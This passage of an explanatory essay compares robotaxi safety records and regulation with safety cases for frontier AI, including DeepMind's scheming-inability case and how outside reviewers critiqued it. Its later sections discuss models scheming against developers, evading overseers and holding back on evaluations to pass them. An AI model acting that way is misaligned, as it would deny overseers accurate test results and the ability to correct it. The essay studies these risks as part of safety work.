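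Survey evidence suggests that people want a much larger improvement than 10%. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, and its 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes them about 20 times as safe. Its record on deaths is too short to show whether it meets either level.

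These multiples depend on the human baseline used, and what people say about a hypothetical car is weak evidence of what they will do. Waymo's passengers chose to ride without waiting for a hundredfold improvement in safety, but pedestrians and other drivers had no choice about sharing the road with the cars.

### The Cruise dragging

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed and stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

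In Koopman's analysis, the robotaxi accelerated towards someone on a crossing before the crash, but so did the human driver beside it. The robotaxi detected the first collision but did not respond until the pedestrian was in its own lane. It could have stopped in time only by reacting faster than an alert human. A human driver might have done no better up to this point, but Koopman argues that no reasonable human would then have driven off after watching someone go under the car.

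Cruise claimed to crash much less often than human ride-hail drivers. Even if that was true, it was a poor answer to the dragging, because the dragging was a specific fault that engineers could address and that other cars running the same software might have repeated. The case is weaker evidence for Koopman's prediction about the public. Cruise suspended its operations afterwards, but the news coverage focused on its lack of openness about the dragging, so it is hard to know how people would have reacted to the crash alone.

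### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus problem is a clearer test of whether being safer on average is enough, because the company reported no collisions from the fault. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out because the software misclassified them as blocking the bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior and reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault.

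Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and decided on a recall in December, after its Safety Board had reviewed, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

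An incident in Austin in January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. If human drivers illegally pass school buses often enough, Waymo's cars could be safer than human drivers around school buses and still illegally pass some while children are boarding.

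On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation, and the first one Waymo identified, in September 2025, did not.

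In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo reported minor injuries. An alert human driver might have hit the child too, but investigators also need to ask whether the car should already have been driving more slowly, given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman criticizes Waymo's NIEON model of an attentive driver for leaving out this question, since it compares responses only after the conflict becomes visible.

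### How a fleet can pass one test and fail the other

American regulators look for the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR), which is also how the main car-safety standards define safety. It means that society would judge none of the remaining risks unacceptable in the context. The American criteria include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how useful the product is, and whether engineers could feasibly remove the risk. Koopman and Widen observe that in practice regulators apply this test to one behaviour at a time, mainly through recalls.

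A fleet can therefore have a positive risk balance and still fail AUR. Road workers are a small group, so a fleet could put them in much more danger with little effect on its overall crash rate. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo recorded eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

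Koopman also imagines the opposite case, a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars often miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions, but they have no particular defect for a recall to fix. Because young drivers crash more than older ones, the city's roads would become more dangerous, yet the regulator would have no clear reason to act. This is a gap in enforcement more than in the definition, since society could also judge a high overall crash rate to be an unreasonable risk.

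Some of the disagreement is about what "positive risk balance" means. In a 2021 paper on how positive risk balance relates to "absence of unreasonable risk," Francesca Favarò of Waymo argued that people use the first term in two senses and misunderstand each other when they don't distinguish them. She concluded that the two senses are compatible and that a broader approach to safety can include both.

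### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo agrees that an average is not enough. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, call the choice between total harm and behaviour in single events a false one, and say that Waymo has long argued for measuring both. They set out twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready. Seven of them address concerns that Koopman also raises.

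| Koopman's concern | Waymo's criterion | How Waymo judges it |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than human drivers cause | Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates, by severity, against an adjusted human benchmark |
| Poor defensive driving | Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts, against a reference driver such as NIEON |
| Risk transfer | Vulnerable road users | Qualitative review of encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
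| Breaking traffic law | Rules of the road | Test scores, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
| Blocking roads and emergency vehicles | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Specific defects | Risk management; field safety | Tracking of known risks; monitoring of cars in service |

The other five cover system hazards, cybersecurity, testing against requirements, situations with a high potential for injury, and the worst plausible result of each software bug.

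Koopman and Waymo differ more over what to do when the results conflict. Koopman would rule out a vehicle for failing a single limit. Waymo gives no criterion precedence, and its senior staff weigh all twelve together, although Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Waymo is right that a company can measure both kinds of safety, but the paper offers no rule for deciding what to do with a fleet that is excellent on average and bad around school buses.

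The paper also gives no numerical targets. The criterion for high-severity situations has an X in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on what to measure. Until then, Waymo sets its own targets before each review. A committee of its senior leaders makes a recommendation, and its Safety Board decides whether to approve the release, how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* presents the publication as a step towards transparency. Outsiders can see from it what the company examines, but not how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch.

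### Which test lawmakers choose

Lawmakers have not settled on one test either. Of two American bills from 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act uses a test of unreasonable risk, while the BUILD America 250 Act would require automated trucks to be at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. The United Nations rules of 2026 use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, which is stricter than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

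The choice of test would matter in a case like Waymo's. If the truck bill's test is an overall comparison, a company could defend a truck that sometimes passes stopped school buses by pointing to its low crash rate. Under an unreasonable-risk test, the regulator could act on the school-bus problem alone. The comparison with human drivers would work better against a fleet of cars that all drive like 18-year-olds. The UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver helps with both problems, because such a driver stops for school buses and doesn't drive like an inexperienced teenager. However, regulators still have to decide what that driver would have done in each situation.

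Critics of the SELF DRIVE Act object that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the regulator, NHTSA. The agency might then read a company's safety case for the first time after a serious crash. Before launch, the company alone would have decided how much risk was reasonable.

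## Why is UL 4600 cited as a model for AI safety cases, and how far does it fit?

UL 4600 has had less influence on AI safety cases than its detail might suggest. Researchers writing about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) usually borrow the general safety case method and cite its history in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The few who cite UL 4600 itself do so for particular features.

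*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cites UL 4600 twice, as an example of guidance that makes safety cases cheaper to write and among guidelines that help reviewers spot common mistakes. It relies more on a 2022 book by Koopman, which it cites for keeping a safety case up to date, for tracking indicators after release, and for the objective that a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver.

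The other influential early proposal, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), shows no obvious influence from UL 4600. It draws on the use of safety cases in six British industries, and its bibliography has no entry for UL or Koopman. *Safety cases at AISI*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute announced its research programme in 2024, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also start from assurance cases in general. They want the steps of an argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, which is stricter than the inductive reasoning common in safety cases for cars.

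The standard's influence is easier to see in work on machines. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) acknowledges that UL 4600 had already attached safety performance indicators to parts of an assurance case. McGeorge and Glomsrud's *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) cites UL 4600 for requiring an assurance case that covers a system's whole life. Koopman has since extended his own approach to "embodied AI", which includes robotaxis, drones and household robots but not chatbots. Even in that field, James (2026) quotes him as saying, "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices".

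### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

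Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for stating its reasoning unusually clearly and for publishing its tests. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or said whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and safeguards around it. It limited the claim to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In UL 4600's terms, the safety case did not clearly define its item or its ODD.

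The reviewers also disputed the claim about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent erroneous orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither required stealth. Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss fell below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. CrowdStrike is a good example because, although it was an accident, it shows that a single change can do enormous damage if it gets past ordinary checks. A scheming model with the same access could make such a change on purpose.

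The reviewers did take one method from car safety, but from ISO 26262 rather than UL 4600. They rated the hazard by how severe it would be, how many situations could expose people to it and how easily someone could regain control. Exposure could be high if Gemini works on products such as Search and Android, and control is uncertain because a scheming model might evade its overseers.

### Which features carry over

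UL 4600 leaves developers free to choose their own technology, and that freedom carries over easily to AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because rules about specific techniques would soon be out of date. UK AISI gives a similar reason, that developers take different approaches to safety and each can write an argument to suit its own.

UL 4600 has long lists of hazards and faulty arguments, which Koopman described to Mobility Engineering as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things". General-purpose AI seems to have no close counterpart to these lists. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. These help developers organise a safety case but are less useful for finding what they have forgotten. Several researchers have published catalogues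 of AI harms, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A shared list like UL 4600's would be useful and take fairly little work to start. It could begin with the mistakes that the DeepMind reviewers found.

Independent assessment of AI safety cases already happens occasionally. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case went further than UL 4600 requires of an independent assessor by looking for counterexamples and arguing for the opposite conclusion. However, they worked mostly from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind. A UL 4600 assessor would normally see much more of the evidence, but could be a colleague of the people who wrote the argument.

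Indicators that can show a claim to be false are harder to transfer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer who claims that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests should measure the actual share after release. Lee and colleagues similarly propose linking claims to live measurements. But a developer can easily count only the requests its safeguards stop, because those they miss look like ordinary traffic. If one conversation in a million contained a dangerous request that the safeguards missed, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, even if reviewers made no mistakes. Developers can also send their own test requests, but these show only how the safeguards handle tricks the testers know.

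The last feature is revision after each update. Buhl and colleagues would require a review of the safety case after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. In their illustrative example, the developer must also write a new safety case once further training takes more than 10% of the computing power used for the original training. DeepMind tests at intervals instead. If a model stays below an alert level, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers object that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that are missing according to the safety case, so the argument should include the conditions that would make it invalid.

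Companies that build products on someone else's model also face the risk that the supplier may change the model without telling them. UL 4600 treats a cloud service that affects safety as part of the item the safety case covers, so a car company has to account for changes to the service. These AI companies could adopt the same rule, but they would need the supplier's cooperation.

### No bounded environment

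A robotaxi company can exclude snow or freeways from its ODD and build a car that stops when it encounters them. The developer of a general-purpose model usually releases it for open-ended use, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who prevents deliberate abuse of an autonomous system and who handles its departure from the intended environment. A car's developer can address much of this with sensors and maps. A model may have only the text of a request, which can be the same whether it comes from a student or an attacker.

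A developer could write separate safety cases for narrower uses, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. Lee and colleagues illustrate their templates with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. This system resembles a robotaxi much more than a chatbot does, because it has one job, known users and a human process to compare it with. Its evaluations may have no correct answer to check against, so its owner might have to argue that it does no worse than the existing process. That comparison is useful, but if the officials are biased or inconsistent, a system that matches them will be too.

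A safety case limited to the uses a developer has approved would leave out much of the danger from the underlying model, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon will not keep to those uses.

### What would replace the human driver?

Positive risk balance makes sense for cars because a robotaxi trip usually replaces a trip with a human driver, and there are records of how often human drivers crash. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI model that helps someone make a weapon, because the model doesn't replace a more dangerous human adviser.

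AI developers often use marginal risk instead, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues compare this with a European transport rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the state of the art. They warn that AI developers have no agreed baseline. Some use human performance or the world before general-purpose AI, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's.

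The choice matters because some of these baselines change over time. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high (1.1 to the power of 10). Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. Using competitors' models as the baseline creates another problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also recommends measuring the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

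Using the level of risk without AI as the baseline keeps the point of comparison fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates this baseline from historical rates and expert judgement. This works for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but the paper notes that no such baseline exists for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

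The other option is an absolute limit. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the formula used for robotaxi miles, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to show this by counting. Aviation has the same difficulty, since American rules allow no more than one failure in a billion flight hours for faults that would prevent a safe landing. Aircraft engineers therefore analyse how parts fail and combine. AI developers can't yet do the same because, as Lee and colleagues explain, they discover much of what a model can do only after training it and can't trace its behaviour to components they understand.

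Most AI developers use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds stand in for risk without measuring how likely or severe the harm would be. A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600 also leaves the acceptable level of risk open, although car companies can use the human crash rate as a benchmark. DeepMind has written that society should decide what counts as severe harm, and the reviewers reply that until society does, DeepMind has to say what its safety case covers. Both are right, but any definition DeepMind gave would still be its own rather than society's. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that such judgements need input from regulators and the people affected.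 They also show why a strict-sounding rule may not settle which risks are acceptable. After Europe required makers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible" regardless of cost, at least one consultant advised clients to put their thinking about costs in a separate document.

### A crash rate and a biological weapon

A robotaxi company might claim that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and an AI company might claim that its model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon.

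| | The car's crash rate | The model's help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Injury crashes on public roads | Results on tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same places | The same person with existing tools |
| When the evidence exists | Mostly after launch | Before release |
| Main weakness | A badly chosen baseline, or software that has since changed | Testers who choose the wrong tasks or fail to draw out the model's full ability |
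| How the company might learn it was wrong | Crashes accumulate | A better test, a report of misuse or an attack |

Clymer and colleagues call the second argument an inability argument and describe how it would work. A red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, lists ways that someone could use an unrestricted version of the model to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs safer "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. Developers train the model further on examples of people doing the tasks well, then test it again. If it still fails, they have strong evidence that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, provided the extra training was effective and the red team did not miss a route that real attackers would find.

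This argument has an advantage over a crash rate because the company can make it before anyone is hurt. Koopman and Wagner's circular problem, that only large-scale driving can show large-scale driving is safe, doesn't arise in the same way. If a model fails even the easy tasks by a wide margin, that is good evidence for the claim.

The evidence gets much weaker as the model improves. Suppose that 100 volunteers try to complete a harmless substitute for the whole project with the model's help, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on their success rate is about 3%. At that rate, about 30 out of 1,000 people with bad intentions would succeed. A robotaxi company can make an uncertain estimate more precise by driving more, though some ordinary crashes will happen along the way. An AI company can recruit more volunteers, but it can't rely on counting real attacks to correct its estimate, because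 the first one might kill thousands.

Once a model can do the tasks, the company needs a different argument. It might claim that its safeguards stop people from using the ability, or that the model reliably refuses to help. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had no well-established way to support such arguments, and expected the stakes to be higher by the time developers needed to make them.

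Models may also behave differently when tested. A self-driving car may pass a test by luck, but its software has no reason to drive better during one. Buhl and colleagues warn that an AI system might change its behaviour to pass an evaluation, so a low score could mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it is holding back. The extra training that Clymer and colleagues recommend partly addresses this by pushing the model to show what it can do. Evidence from inside the model would be better, but it is hard to get because researchers understand too little about how models work, which also prevents component analysis.

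### Have AI developers borrowed the method or just the name?

The strongest criticism of AI safety cases comes from safety engineers who support the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that researchers justify AI safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in other industries, but leave out much of what those industries do. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions from the start, and tests are only part of the evidence. Proposed AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and rely on nobody having found anything dangerous in it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for attaching evidence to a claim with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

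UL 4600 has most to offer here because it covers the product's whole life and requires the developer to justify each link between claim and evidence. AI researchers could also learn these practices from older safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from a group based largely at the University of York, proposes a whole-system approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI.

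Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case against the system alongside the developer's safety case for it, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using both together would fail, and doing so would directly address Leveson's worry about one-sided evidence.

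The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects on more basic grounds. He thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development, and that his criticism fits cases written only at the end. That is a fair defence of the ideal, though Greenblatt could reply that companies under pressure will leave the writing until the end. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe that they do. The DeepMind review is one small example in favour of safety cases, since the reviewers were able to challenge the claim about stealth because DeepMind had written it down.

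### What developers publish, and what the law requires

Most AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. A safety case would also need an argument that following the policy makes a particular model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed six other companies, including Mistral AI, that had promised a framework but not published one.

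Anthropic comes closer to a safety case with its risk reports, which the independent evaluator METR has reviewed. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case call METR's review the work most similar to their own. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it as research.

No law appears to require an AI developer to produce a safety case. The EU's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Buhl and colleagues propose that regulators use safety cases to judge whether developers have done enough, as they do for nuclear plants. Regulators would then need staff who can find the flaws in a safety case, and the DeepMind review took months to cover one type of risk in one model.
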